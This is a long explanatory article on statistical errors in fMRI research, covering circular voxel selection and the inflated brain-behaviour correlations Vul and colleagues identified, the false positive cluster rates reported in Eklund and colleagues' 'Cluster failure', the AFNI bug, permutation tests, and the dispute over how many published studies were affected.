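Vul and colleagues offered two ways to estimate the correlation without bias. The first is to choose the voxels without looking at the questionnaire scores. In the study of social rejection, for instance, the researchers could have searched each person's anterior cingulate for voxels that responded more to being excluded than to being included, averaged their responses into one number per person, and only then computed a single correlation with the distress ratings. Because researchers find the region separately in each person, this method also avoids assuming that a given voxel has the same function in everyone's brain.

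Selecting the voxels that respond most to a task may miss the ones that vary with a trait. For example, some parts of the cingulate might respond strongly in sensitive people and negatively in others. Their average response would then be zero, and a search for responsive voxels would miss them.

The second method deals with that by splitting the scans. If each person did four runs of the exclusion game and four of a neutral version, the researchers can use two of each to find the voxels that correlate best with distress, then measure the correlation in those voxels using the other four runs. In the random simulation, the first half would still produce about 100 voxels with correlations near 0.8. Their average correlation in the second half would be about zero, because its noise would be independent of the noise in the first half.

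Splitting the data weakens the analysis less than it might seem. Halving the scans makes each person's measurement about 1.4 times as noisy, but the number of people stays the same. Researchers run only one test on the second half, using voxels already chosen, so they don't need to correct for thousands of comparisons there.

Splitting the data in half may not be strict enough, because both halves come from the same people. If the most anxious members of a group of 13 happen to have an unusually responsive cingulate, the correlation will appear in both halves even if it doesn't hold for anyone else. Vul and colleagues later accepted that researchers may need to test the result in different people, not only in different scans of the same people.

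Neither method helps if researchers report only their significant results. Yarkoni imagined a study in which researchers choose ten regions by anatomy before looking at any activity, which makes it fully independent by Vul's standard. The true correlation is 0.4 in all ten regions, there are 20 participants, and the threshold is p < 0.005 to allow for ten tests, so a correlation must reach 0.6 to be significant. Each region has a 13 per cent chance of reaching 0.6, so on average one or two of the ten will. Those correlations will average 0.69, far above the true value. Publishing all ten would avoid this bias.

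Yarkoni concluded that small samples, combined with strict thresholds, were the main cause of the inflated correlations and that nonindependence was a lesser one. His first recommendation was to scan more people. He called 20 participants "flatly unacceptable" for a study of individual differences, and calculated that 50 would give only a 66 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 in a whole-brain search at p < 0.001.

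Vul and colleagues agreed that sample size mattered. In their own survey, larger studies had smaller correlations, and the pattern was about as strong in independent studies as in nonindependent ones. But they saw small samples and nonindependent analysis as parts of one problem. Psychologists already knew about the file drawer problem, in which journals publish significant results and the rest go unpublished. A search of the whole brain makes the same kind of selection within a single study, discarding tens of thousands of correlations and keeping the highest.

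The statisticians Martin Lindquist and Andrew Gelman suggested fixing the estimates themselves. Lindquist and Gelman, in *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*, proposed a *multilevel model*, which treats the voxels as members of a population and uses all of them to judge how much correlations really vary across the brain. It then pulls each voxel's estimate towards the overall average, and pulls noisy estimates further. In its simplest form,

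adjusted estimate = average + (observed − average) × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the true correlations across voxels and N is the variance due to noise. Take a study of 16 people, where the noise in a correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.25, and suppose the true correlations are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.15. Then V is 0.0225, N is 0.0625, and the fraction is about 0.26. An observed correlation of 0.8 becomes roughly 0.2. The result depends on getting the spread right, and real voxels are correlated with their neighbours, which complicates the model considerably. Lindquist and Gelman thought this difficulty was probably one reason why nobody was doing it.

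### What the critics disputed

The strongest objections came from researchers whose methods Vul and colleagues had criticised. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, argued that Vul and colleagues had misdescribed the procedure. (Lieberman had co-written the social rejection study.) They said researchers run one test at every voxel, correct for the number of voxels, and report the voxels that pass, without testing them again. In their view, the published correlation only restates the result of that test, and the scatterplot lets readers check for outliers.

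A search of the whole brain is a valid way to find out where a correlation exists, if the correction for multiple comparisons is sound. Vul and colleagues said in their reply that they had no objection to such a search, and admitted that their simulations of pure noise might have suggested otherwise. Lindquist and Gelman were also convinced that most of the studies had run one test rather than two. But they added that the reported correlation would still be "radically inflated", so showing that a study ran only one test does not show that its reported correlation is the right size.

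Vul and colleagues checked the literature to see whether anyone had taken the correlations at face value. They found a 2005 article, co-written by Lieberman, that compared a nonindependent brain correlation with an independent correlation between two behavioural measures. It reported that activity in the cingulate accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in how accurately people sensed their own bodies, against 16 per cent for self-reported neuroticism, and suggested that brain imaging might explain far more about human behaviour than questionnaires could. In a university press release, another researcher called his own correlations "insanely strong". These are selected examples, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the correlations were only a way of restating a p-value.

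Lieberman and colleagues accepted that the correlations were biased upwards but argued that the bias was modest, about 0.12. This was the difference between the average nonindependent correlation and the average independent one in Vul's survey. It is weak evidence because the two averages come from different studies of different traits. The independent correlations are probably inflated too, because correlations from small studies had to be large to reach significance and be published. The difference therefore doesn't show how far either average is from the true value.

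The direct way to measure the bias is to reanalyse the same data with and without circular selection. Vul and colleagues knew of one such case when they wrote their reply. Russell Poldrack and Jeanette Mumford found that a correlation fell from about 0.81 to about 0.56 when they chose the voxels using some runs and measured them in others. The share of variation explained fell from 66 per cent to 31 per cent. This one dataset might not be typical. Poldrack and Mumford also found some correlations above 0.8 in regions chosen independently of the data, so a very high correlation does not prove that the selection was circular.

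Lieberman and colleagues gave another reason to think the bias was small. Choosing voxels by a contrast between tasks tends to favour voxels that respond similarly in everyone, and a measure that hardly varies between people cannot correlate strongly with anything. They estimated that the independent correlations might therefore be too low by about 0.13. Vul and colleagues tested this by comparing independent studies that chose voxels by a contrast with those that used only anatomy, which would not have this problem. The difference was close to zero, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.06.

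The two sides also disagreed about whether random numbers were a fair model of the studies. Lieberman and colleagues pointed out that the simulation used ten people, whereas the surveyed studies averaged 18, and that with 18 people noise alone rarely produces a correlation of 0.8. But the studies that reported correlations of 0.8 averaged 12 participants, and none had more than 16.

Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.’s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, objected to the noise examples for another reason. The simulation and the weather station both assume that there are no real effects to find. If a study has properly corrected its threshold, most or all of the voxels that pass contain real effects, so examples without any are irrelevant. They thought Vul et al.’s paper made only two points, that fMRI studies must correct for multiple comparisons and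 that they should describe their methods better. Experienced researchers already knew both, they thought, and the paper presented them with "alarmist rhetoric". They noted that geneticists routinely publish plots of uncorrected p-values from hundreds of thousands of tests, and that nobody wants to ban these plots because geneticists know how to read them.

The criticism of the 0.74 ceiling was technically correct, because the formula limits the correlation in the whole population, and the correlation in a sample can be higher or lower. Nichols and Poline said that with 25 participants the margin of error is about 0.4, so a measured correlation of 0.9 is consistent with a true one of 0.7. Their rule of thumb gives too wide a margin for correlations this high. A more exact method, which they mention in a footnote, gives a range of about 0.78 to 0.96 for the same example, which excludes 0.7.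 But the studies in question had fewer than 25 participants. With 12 participants and a measured correlation of 0.8, the more exact method gives a range of about 0.42 to 0.94, which includes values below the ceiling.

Lieberman also argued, in an interview with Lehrer (*In Defense of the Value of Social Neuroscience*), that the limit on a study's correlations depends on how reliable its own measures are, so an average from other studies may not apply. Vul and colleagues conceded that they were wrong to call any particular correlation "impossibly high", since the only absolute limit on a sample correlation is 1.

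About 85 per cent of the correlations above 0.74 came from studies that had selected voxels because their correlations were high. The sampling argument cannot explain this pattern. Chance should push correlations below their true value as often as above it, regardless of how researchers chose their voxels.

A correlation combines how large an effect is with how consistent it is, so Nichols and Poline also recommended reporting a corrected p-value for the evidence and, separately, the size of the effect in meaningful units, such as points on a questionnaire per 1 per cent change in the BOLD signal. This would make the numbers easier to interpret, but they acknowledged that the effect size would still come from selected voxels.

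Every commentator, including those who defended the studies, accepted the main statistical claim that the correlations came out too high. The disagreement was over how much this mattered, and part of it was about what brain imaging is for. Nichols and Poline wanted to know where in the brain a relationship exists, which a corrected map shows. Vul and colleagues thought the location was of little use without the size of the correlation, because with precise enough measurements almost every part of the brain would correlate a little with almost everything.

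### An old error with several names

Psychologists had made and caught the same mistake decades earlier. To build an aptitude test, they would try out a large pool of questions, keep the ones that best predicted an outcome such as graduating from college, and then use the same students to show how well the finished test predicted it. In 1950 Edward Cureton called validity figures produced this way "baloney", because the procedure gave him a test that seemed highly valid even when the outcomes were random.

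Vul and colleagues noted that survey researchers call this error selection bias, and that in machine learning it is known as testing on the training data. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, W. Kyle Simmons, Patrick Bellgowan and Chris Baker called it *double dipping*, or circular analysis, in a 2009 *Nature Neuroscience* paper that covered neuroscience as a whole. It can happen whenever a method produces far more measurements than researchers will report. A researcher who picks out part of a neural network because it matches a concept can make the same mistake.

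Vul and colleagues found that 28 of 53 studies used the same data to select voxels and to estimate their correlations with traits. They surveyed only studies that correlated brain activity with traits, so the rate may differ in other areas of brain imaging. They picked this area because they first noticed the problem there, and they said they had no evidence that it was worse there than elsewhere.

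### How large are the correlations really?

If the early correlations were inflated, larger studies should find smaller ones. Yarkoni cited a 2002 study of 14 people that found correlations of −0.63 to −0.84 between a personality trait similar to extraversion and activity in the anterior cingulate during a memory task. Three years later, the same laboratory repeated the test with 53 people and found the effect again, but at −0.28. Yarkoni also knew of no fMRI study with 50 or more participants that had reported a correlation of 0.8, although larger studies should have been better at detecting such strong relationships if they existed.

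He suspected that small studies made weak, widespread correlations look strong and local. Suppose neuroticism correlates at 0.3 with activity in half of the brain. A study of 20 people would detect the correlation in perhaps a couple of spots, and would measure it there at 0.75 or higher. The researchers would wrongly conclude that neuroticism depends strongly on a few small regions.

By the 2020s, datasets were large enough to check these correlations. In 2022, Scott Marek and colleagues published an analysis of how brain measurements relate to behaviour across thousands of people. According to WashU Medicine, where Marek worked, the median correlation they could reproduce was 0.01, while similar published studies routinely reported 0.2 or more. Marek pointed out that even height and weight correlate at only about 0.4, and asked why anyone had believed that brain function and depression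 would correlate at 0.8.

The median covers a great many pairs of brain measures and behaviours, including some that nobody had a particular reason to think were related, so a well-chosen pair may have a correlation above 0.01. But the gap is large enough to change how many people a study needs. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation *r* at p < 0.05, a study needs roughly 7.85 / *r*² people. That is about 200 people for a correlation of 0.2, about 800 for 0.1 and nearly 80,000 for 0.01, all for a single test with no correction for multiple comparisons.

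Small samples can get even the direction of a correlation wrong. The Transmitter's *Power shortages dim results of many neuroimaging studies* describes researchers who drew samples of between 25 and 32,572 people from large collections of brain scans, including the UK Biobank. Some samples of 25 showed a strong positive link between cognitive ability and the way brain regions communicate at rest, some showed a strong negative link, and some showed none. The results remained unstable until the samples reached about 1,000 people.

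Even samples of 1,000 or more can be too small. In another comparison that The Transmitter reported, maps of the link between resting brain activity and intelligence differed considerably between two matched groups of 1,000 children, and reproducibility was still poor with 2,000. Geneticists had the same problem more than ten years earlier. Their early studies linking genes to traits were too small for the effects they were looking for, so they increased their samples, eventually into the millions.

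Most brain imaging laboratories cannot afford to scan very large samples, because an hour of scanning can cost $1,000. Researchers have therefore also looked for ways to detect correlations with fewer people. One is to improve the measurements. The reliability formula applies to both the brain measure and the personality measure, and researchers who study clinical and cognitive tests have argued that the field worried about the reliability of scans but neglected that of questionnaires. If the true correlation is 0.2 and both measures have a reliability of 0.4, the expected correlation is 0.08, which takes about 1,200 people to detect. If both reliabilities rise to 0.7, the expected correlation is 0.14, which takes about 400 people. Better measurement can therefore make a study considerably cheaper, but it cannot raise the expected correlation above its true value.

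Others have pointed out that the problem mainly affects comparisons *between* people. In recent work on comparisons within the same people, many results held up even in samples of fewer than 100.

A third approach is to predict a trait from the whole brain at once instead of searching for a single region. Researchers train a model on some people and measure its accuracy in others, which applies the split-data remedy across people. *The functional neurobiology of negative affective traits across regions, networks, signatures* (2025) used this approach to study traits such as a tendency towards negative emotion. No single voxel's contribution to the model's prediction survived correction for multiple comparisons. A much looser threshold picked out about 13,000 voxels, scattered over 88 of 489 brain regions. Removing any one region or network from the model barely affected its accuracy in the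 held-out people, lowering the correlation by at most 0.03. Patterns of brain activity that earlier research had linked to emotion did not predict the traits. This is one study, but it fits Yarkoni's guess that traits depend weakly on much of the brain.

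## Why did standard fMRI software report too many false clusters?

While tracing the inflated correlations, Vul and colleagues noticed a separate mistake in how researchers decided which patches of activity were real. Many of the articles in their survey counted a group of voxels as a finding if it contained at least 10 adjacent voxels, each with a p-value below 0.005. These articles presented the thresholds as a correction for the number of voxels, citing Forman, Cohen and colleagues (1995), *Improved assessment of significant activation in functional magnetic resonance imaging*. Lieberman and Cunningham recommended the same thresholds in 2009, but as a compromise, and acknowledged that they were uncorrected.

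### The ten-voxel rule

The social rejection study reported that this rule cut the chance of a false positive at any one voxel to less than one in a million. Vul and colleagues doubted this and checked it with AlphaSim, a program in the fMRI package AFNI. AlphaSim generates images of pure noise, applies a study's smoothing and thresholds to them, and counts how often clusters of each size appear. With the study's settings (77,824 voxels of about 3 × 3 × 4 millimetres and an 8-millimetre blur), nearly every noise image contained a cluster of 10 or more voxels. The chance of a false positive at each voxel was 0.002, at least two thousand times the claimed figure.

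To keep the familywise error rate at 5 per cent, the researchers would have needed to ignore clusters of fewer than 41 voxels. That calculation treats the whole image as brain. If the brain filled only a tenth of the image, noise would still produce a cluster of 10 voxels in 60 per cent of runs, and the minimum cluster size would be 27 voxels. Even these minimums may be too small, because scans are already somewhat smooth before anyone blurs them, and a user who enters only the added blur into AlphaSim gets cut-offs that are too low.

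The one-in-a-million figure seems to have come from a misread table. Vul and colleagues traced it to a list of error rates in a 1995 paper by Forman, Cohen and colleagues. Those rates were for a single flat slice with very light smoothing, 0.6 of a pixel wide, but the social rejection study used a three-dimensional volume with smoothing more than two voxels wide. Both differences make large clusters of noise more likely, because smoothing makes noise clumpier and a voxel in a volume has more neighbours than a pixel in a slice. The 1995 method was sound in principle. It involved working out how often noise produces clusters of each size, and the paper reported that this could make a study up to five times as sensitive as tightening the threshold for each pixel.

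Researchers who used the ten-voxel rule had skipped that calculation. Most others let their software do it, and a few years later researchers found that the results were often wrong too.

### How cluster inference works

Cluster inference judges a group of adjacent voxels by its size instead of testing each voxel separately. Noise can easily push one voxel over a threshold but, as Stelzer and colleagues explain, is less likely to push two neighbours over together. A large cluster can therefore be good evidence of a real response even if none of its voxels would survive a Bonferroni correction. The method suits most researchers because, as Mehler notes in *Journal Club on “Cluster Failure”*, they want to know about brain regions, not single voxels. In Yeung's survey, 270 of 388 studies used it.

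The software first discards every voxel that does not pass a *cluster-defining threshold*, usually a p-value of 0.01 or 0.001. It then groups the remaining voxels that touch each other and counts the voxels in each group. It treats a cluster as significant if noise alone would produce one at least that large anywhere in the brain in fewer than 5 per cent of studies. Because this test uses the largest cluster that noise would produce in the whole brain, it corrects for multiple comparisons.

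A significant cluster shows that there is probably a real effect somewhere inside it, but not that every voxel responds, so a very large cluster gives little information about where the effect is.

SPM and FSL, two of the three main packages, use *random field theory* to calculate how large noise clusters get. The theory treats the noise in a brain map as a smooth random landscape, with the threshold as a water level and the clusters as islands above it. The calculation combines the volume of the brain and the smoothness of the noise into a count of *resels*, which are blocks whose width in each direction equals the smoothness of the noise in that direction.

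The standard formulas date from the early 1990s. For a threshold that lies *u* standard deviations above zero, and a brain containing *R* resels,

expected number of noise clusters, *m* = 0.117 × *R* × (*u*² − 1) × e^(−*u*²/2)

The expected number of voxels above the threshold is the p-value multiplied by the number of voxels. Dividing that by *m* gives the average size of a noise cluster. A further formula describes how sizes vary around the average:

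chance that a noise cluster has at least *k* voxels = e^(−*β* × *k*^(2/3))

where *β* is the number that makes the average come out right. Finally,

familywise error rate = 1 − e^(−*m* × that chance)

Take an invented brain of 128,000 voxels, each 2 millimetres wide, with noise that is smooth over 8 millimetres. It contains 2,000 resels, and the formulas give these results:

| | Threshold p < 0.01 | Threshold p < 0.001 |
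|---|---|---|
| Voxels above the threshold by chance | 1,280 | 128 |
| Noise clusters expected | 69 | 17 |
| Average size of a noise cluster | 19 voxels | 8 voxels |
| Smallest significant cluster | about 270 voxels | about 80 voxels |

If the theory is right, both columns give the same 5 per cent error rate. A researcher who chooses 0.01 gets more and larger clusters, but each cluster must meet a larger minimum size.

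*Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015) lists the assumptions behind the standard formulas for testing clusters. The noise must be equally smooth everywhere in the brain, and the correlation between two voxels must fall with distance along a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve. The threshold that defines clusters must also be high, because at low thresholds clusters merge and develop holes, and the formulas miscount them. Testing voxels one at a time needs fewer assumptions, and in particular doesn't require constant smoothness or a Gaussian correlation.

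AFNI, the third main package, simulates noise instead of using the formulas, as AlphaSim does. But its simulations also assumed that noise has the same smoothness everywhere and a bell-shaped correlation, so they could not show what happens when those assumptions are false.

### Three million experiments with nothing to find

Researchers had mostly tested these methods on simulated data because scanning people is expensive, but it is hard to simulate all the sources of noise in a real person's scan. By the 2010s, laboratories were sharing enough scans to test the methods on real noise. *Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) used scans of 499 healthy people as null data for 3 million group analyses.

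Eklund and colleagues took scans of people who had rested without a task and analysed them as if the people had been doing one, for example for 10 seconds out of every 20, or for 2 seconds followed by 6 seconds of rest. They drew random groups of 20 or 40 people and ran each package's recommended analysis to test either whether the whole group responded to the imaginary task or whether one half responded more than the other. They repeated this with four amounts of smoothing and two cluster-defining thresholds, running 1,000 random analyses for each combination of settings. Because there was no task, they could count any analysis that reported a significant cluster as a false positive. A method that works should produce a false positive in about 5 per cent of analyses, though the rate measured over 1,000 analyses would normally vary by chance between about 3.6 and 6.4 per cent.

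Some critics doubted that these scans were really null data, because the brain is active at rest. That objection does not apply to the comparisons between two groups. Eklund and colleagues split healthy people from the same site at random, so there was no real difference between the groups to find, whatever their brains were doing at rest.

The table combines results from the 2016 paper, its 2015 version and Nichols's summary in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), a post on the blog of his research group, NISOx. The 2015 version used data from 396 of the people in the 2016 paper. "Formula or simulation" refers to the standard methods in SPM, FSL and AFNI.

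| Method | Analyses with at least one false positive (target: 5%) |
|---|---|
| Single voxels, corrected by formula | 5% or less |
| Clusters at p < 0.01, formula or simulation | often 50% or more, up to 70% |
| Clusters at p < 0.001, formula or simulation | almost always above 5%, sometimes within the margin of error |
| Ten-voxel rule at p < 0.001 | 50–90% |
| Permutation test, two groups compared | about 5% |
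| Permutation test, one group | about 5% in some settings, higher in others |

The 70 per cent figure that science blogs picked up is a familywise error rate for the worst settings. It does not mean that 70 per cent of clusters in published studies are false. Mehler points out that if a task produces large responses in many regions, one false cluster would be a small part of the map.

The choice of threshold mattered more than any other setting, and the packages had different defaults. SPM's was 0.001, FSL's was 0.01, and AFNI had none. People mostly kept what they were given. In a survey of 484 studies that Eklund and colleagues cited, about 70 per cent of SPM users chose 0.001 and about 65 per cent of FSL users chose 0.01. (How many published papers this called into question became a separate dispute.)

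One of FSL's methods, FLAME1, seemed to be an exception, with error rates much lower than the others and often below 5 per cent. This was partly because the data contained no effects. FLAME1 estimates both how much people's responses really differ and how noisy each person's measurement is. When nobody is responding, the true difference between people is zero, and because the estimate cannot be negative, any error in the estimate makes people look more variable than they are, which lowers the test scores. When Eklund and colleagues compared random groups of people who had been doing a real task, where responses did vary, FLAME1 had the same error rate as FSL's ordinary method. Null data can therefore make a method look safer than it would be in a real experiment.

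The evidence is also narrower than the total of three million analyses suggests. The 499 people came from three sites, in Beijing, Cambridge and Oulu, and random groups of 20 drawn from about 200 people overlap a great deal. The analyses measure the error rates at these sites precisely, but not how much rates vary between hundreds of other scanners.

### Noise that spreads too far

Eklund and colleagues looked for the cause by measuring how the noise in their maps was correlated. They shifted each group map by between 1 and 20 millimetres and correlated it with the original. The correlation followed the bell-shaped curve at short distances but stayed above it at longer ones, where the curve falls towards zero (about 0.14 at 10 millimetres and 0.01 at 15 for the reference curve they used). Statisticians call this a long or heavy tail.

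This can explain why the lower threshold did so much worse. In the invented brain, a cluster needs about 270 voxels to be significant at a threshold of 0.01, and a ball of that volume is 16 millimetres across. At 0.001 it needs 80 voxels, or a ball about 11 millimetres across. The sizes of larger clusters depend more on correlations between distant voxels, which the theory gets most wrong. Real noise forms large clusters more often than the formula predicts, so the minimum size is too small.

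Heavier smoothing brings the correlations closer to the expected shape, because the blur is bell-shaped. The amount of smoothing therefore changed the error rates considerably, particularly in FSL.

The software also wrongly assumed that the noise was equally smooth throughout the brain. It was smoother in grey matter, which contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies, than in the white matter that connects them. Eklund and colleagues found the most false clusters in the posterior cingulate, a region towards the back of the brain's inner surface where the noise was especially smooth, and the fewest in white matter. Because the software uses one average smoothness for the whole brain, its minimum cluster size is too small in especially smooth regions.

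Both problems were partly known already. Researchers who use scans to compare brain structure had been warned against cluster inference about 15 years earlier because of uneven smoothness, but few people had checked whether the same applied to fMRI. The long tail also appears in scans of phantoms, the inanimate objects used to test scanners, so resting brain activity cannot be its only cause.

### The AFNI bug

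Eklund and colleagues also found a 15-year-old bug in 3dClustSim, the AFNI program that simulates noise. The program smoothed its random images as if there was nothing beyond their edges. This weakened the noise near the edges, so clusters rarely formed there. The program was in effect searching a smaller brain, so it underestimated how often noise produces large clusters.

The AFNI team fixed the bug in May 2015, while Eklund and colleagues were preparing the first version of their paper. For data with a smoothness of 8 millimetres, the corrected program's minimum cluster size was 15 per cent higher. Lowering the minimum in the invented brain by the same proportion raises its error rate from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent at a threshold of 0.01. That increase matters, but 9 per cent is far below 50 or 70 per cent. SPM and FSL also had inflated error rates, although they did not use the program.

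Besides its bug, AFNI had a problem with its smoothness estimates, which were lower than those from SPM and FSL. It averaged over each person's own scan, while SPM and FSL measured smoothness from the differences between people. Small errors in these estimates have large effects. If the software estimates that the noise in the invented brain is smooth over 7 millimetres when the true figure is 8, it sets the minimum cluster at about 196 voxels instead of 270, and the error rate rises to about 18 per cent.

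Robert Cox, who created AFNI, and his colleagues responded by adding an option that simulates noise with a long tail, a permutation test for groups, and later a clustering method called ETAC. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) reports that ETAC performs better than the long-tail option. The long-tail option still assumes that smoothness is the same everywhere. When Eklund and colleagues used it in 2018 to test whether a single group responded to a pretend task, it produced too many false positives in the Beijing data, even at a threshold of 0.001.

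### The permutation test

A permutation test uses the data to estimate how large clusters get by chance, so it does not need a theory of what noise looks like. Suppose a study compares ten patients with ten healthy people. The software calculates a map of the difference between the groups, applies the cluster-defining threshold and records the size of the largest cluster. It then shuffles the labels "patient" and "healthy" at random among the 20 people and repeats the calculation. After 5,000 shuffles, it has 5,000 values for the largest cluster. If 100 of them are at least as large as the cluster from the real labels, the p-value is 0.02.

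If the groups do not differ, the real labelling is one of 184,756 equally likely ways to divide 20 people into two groups of ten. The permutation test shuffles these labels but leaves each person's scan intact. Every shuffled map keeps the long-range correlations and uneven smoothness, so the test accounts for them without anyone having to measure them. This also explains why the choice of threshold did not affect the test's error rate.

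With only one group, there are no labels to shuffle, so the software instead takes each person's map of the difference between task and rest and randomly reverses its sign or leaves it alone. If the task has no effect and the noise is symmetric around zero, a person's result is as likely to be positive as negative, so reversing it should make no difference. Symmetry is a stronger assumption than shuffling labels requires. The permutation method's failures were in this one-group test, which was accurate in only 60 per cent of the settings in the 2015 analysis and did worst with the Beijing scans and two of the four pretend tasks.

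Eklund and colleagues also ran both kinds of test on four real experiments, including one on gambling and one on judging whether words rhyme. For clusters of about 400 voxels at a threshold of 0.01, the permutation test gave p-values 10 to 100 times higher than FSL's formula did. For clusters of about 100 voxels at 0.001, they were between 1.25 and 10 times higher. In one experiment, a cluster's p-value rose from 0.018 to 0.249, well above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance. Because the true answer in these experiments is unknown, the comparisons alone do not show which test is right. But in the two-group null data, the permutation test had kept the false positive rate to about 5 per cent and the formula had not, which is a good reason to believe the permutation test.

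Permutation testing takes far longer to run, and with 5,000 shuffles it cannot give a p-value below 0.0002. Mehler argues that formula-based cluster inference is still a reasonable choice at a threshold of 0.001, especially when effects are small and a slightly higher error rate seems acceptable in exchange for greater sensitivity. He also cites an analysis suggesting that, at this threshold, the formula-based method keeps the *false discovery rate* close to 5 per cent, even though its familywise error rate is higher.

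### Did the theory fail, or the way people used it?

Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston work at the University College London centre that develops SPM, and Friston helped to create the theory behind it. In *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (Flandin and Friston, 2017), they argued that the results showed nothing wrong with random field theory. Its formulas are approximations that become accurate as the threshold rises, which researchers had known since the 1990s. They wrote that cluster inference failed "when, and only when" researchers set a low threshold. As a rule of thumb, they suggested that the threshold is probably too low if clusters contain more than one peak of activity, and that 0.001 is usually high enough.

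Flandin and Friston repeated the two-group comparison with the Beijing scans, using SPM and a threshold of 0.001, and reported acceptable error rates. Their first response, a 2016 draft of the paper, had concluded that Eklund and colleagues' results "endorse the use of random field theory". The published version concluded that the cluster tests had failed because they violated the theory's assumptions.

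The two sides mostly agree on the threshold. *Cluster-extent based thresholding in fMRI analyses* (Woo, Krishnan and Wager, 2014) recommended 0.001 as the most lenient default two years before *Cluster failure* appeared. Even if experts knew that the theory fails at lenient thresholds, this did not protect FSL users, whose software defaulted to 0.01 without warning them that this was outside the theory's limits.

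The phrase "only when" is harder to defend because, in Nichols's summary, the error rate was almost always above 5 per cent even at a threshold of 0.001. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary also titled *Cluster failure*, suggested a possible reason for the disagreement. Before a group analysis, software stretches each brain scan to fit a common template and recalculates its values on a new grid of voxels. Eklund and colleagues used the default 2-millimetre grid in SPM and FSL, while Flandin and Friston used a 3-millimetre grid, which was closer to the voxel size of the original scans.

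Mueller and colleagues took resting scans of 47 other people and analysed them in SPM as if the people had been doing tasks. They used four grids, from the original voxels of 3 × 3 × 4 millimetres down to cubes of 1 millimetre. A finer grid adds no information, because the software only fills in values between the ones the scanner measured, so the result should not change. But the corrected p-values fell steadily as the grid got finer, in all 47 people and in a group analysis. On average they ended up at less than half their original value. The estimated smoothness also fell, which under the theory makes a given cluster seem less likely to arise by chance.

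Mueller and colleagues worried that researchers might keep refining the grid until a result became significant. Their study does not establish which grid gives the right answer, but it does mean we can't conclude from Flandin and Friston's acceptable error rates that the default settings most people used were reliable.

### The 2018 reanalysis

Flandin and Friston also objected to the tests on a single group, in which Eklund and colleagues had given everyone the same pretend task with the same timing. If something in the scanner changes at the same moments for everyone, such as the signal settling at the start of a session, it could line up with the pretend task in every person. The software would then be detecting a real pattern, and the data would not be null. As evidence, they noted that the permutation test also failed in these cases, which suggests a problem with the data and not with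 the formulas. Scott Slotnick said the pretend tasks were unrealistic because real experiments usually compare two conditions.

Eklund and colleagues repeated their test with two pretend tasks, longer rests between events, and a version in which the order and timing differed for every person. The error rates did not fall, and if anything they rose slightly when each person had different timings. Shared timing therefore does not explain why the standard methods report too many clusters.

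The critics were partly right about the permutation test. Eklund and colleagues examined the activity maps of individual people in the Oulu data and found that several had significant differences between the two pretend tasks near the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein that runs along the top of the brain. Signals from the vein happened to correlate with the pretend tasks in many people, and because the vein is in the same place in everyone, they appeared as a shared response in the group analysis. The two-group permutation tests did not have this problem because both groups have the vein, so its effect cancels out in the comparison. The Oulu scans were also more vulnerable to noise from blood flow and breathing because their voxels had about twice the volume of Beijing's.

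Several standard remedies, such as methods that reduce the influence of outliers, did not work consistently. A program called ICA FIX, which splits each scan into components and removes those that look like noise, did work when combined with a test that looks for decreases in activity as well as increases. Together they brought the false positive rate of the one-group permutation test to about 5 per cent for the Beijing and Cambridge data. For Oulu, the researchers first had to retrain the program on hand-labelled components from ten people's scans. Few laboratories would do this routinely, though Eklund and colleagues expected that plenty of existing data are no better than Oulu's.

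After the same cleaning, FSL's formula still produced too many false clusters at a threshold of 0.001. A stricter significance level did not help much either. In 18,000 analyses of the uncleaned scans, Eklund and colleagues lowered the permitted error rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, which should have removed four out of five false positives but removed fewer than one in three.

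## How many studies did the cluster finding call into question?

Eklund and colleagues defended the error rates they had reported against most of their critics, but they had to withdraw a claim about how much published research those errors affected. They ended the short summary at the front of the 2016 paper by writing that the results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies".

That number was an estimate of how many fMRI papers existed. The 2015 version of the paper gave a total of 28,000, counting every paper in the PubMed database with "fMRI" in its title or abstract, and then said it was "not realistic to redo 28,000 fMRI studies". It therefore already confused the size of the field with the number of doubtful studies. The 2016 version gave a larger count in its summary, where journalists were very likely to see it.

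### Fifteen years and a bug

Within days, ScienceAlert reported that a bug "could invalidate the results of some 40,000 papers" and described the problem as covering the past 15 years of research into brain activity. Wired's headline also mentioned a bug and 15 years. IBTimes UK ran the headline *15 years of brain research has been invalidated by a software bug*, without the "could".

These reports combined two unrelated numbers. The bug in AFNI was 15 years old, and 40,000 was the size of the whole fMRI literature, most of which did not use AFNI. AFNI accounted for 57 of the 480 studies in a 2010–2011 sample that Nichols later used. The bug also had little effect where it did apply. In one example from Eklund and colleagues, fixing it lowered the familywise error rate from 31.0 to 27.1 per cent at a cluster-defining threshold of 0.01, and from 11.5 to 8.6 per cent at 0.001. Most of the excess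 error came from wrong assumptions about noise. Even Pelphrey's *Reckless report exaggerates flaws in brain scan software* (2016), an opinion piece defending brain imaging, described the finding as a warning about a bug.

Neuroskeptic (2016), a blogger who had followed the work since 2012, thought the problem very serious but pointed out in *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* that most brain research does not use fMRI, and that the flaw affects only studies that map which areas respond to a task. Studies of how regions communicate, or of patterns across many voxels, were probably safe.

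### Nichols's estimate

A week after the paper appeared, Nichols wrote on his group's blog, NISOx, that 40,000 was the one number he regretted. He estimated how many papers had used the methods that performed badly by starting with the full literature and multiplying by the fraction that remained at each step. He took the fractions from the surveys by Carp and by Woo and colleagues.

| Papers that… | Fraction | Where the fraction comes from | Papers left |
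|---|---|---|---|
| mention fMRI in the title or abstract | | PubMed search, July 2016 | 40,000 |
| contain original data | 0.80 | 241 of 300 papers (Carp) | 32,000 |
| correct for multiple comparisons | 0.59 | the same 241 papers (Carp) | 18,880 |
| use cluster inference | 0.79 | 607 of about 765 papers (Woo) | 14,915 |
| set a threshold of 0.01 or looser | 0.24 | 115 of 480 papers (Woo) | about 3,580 |

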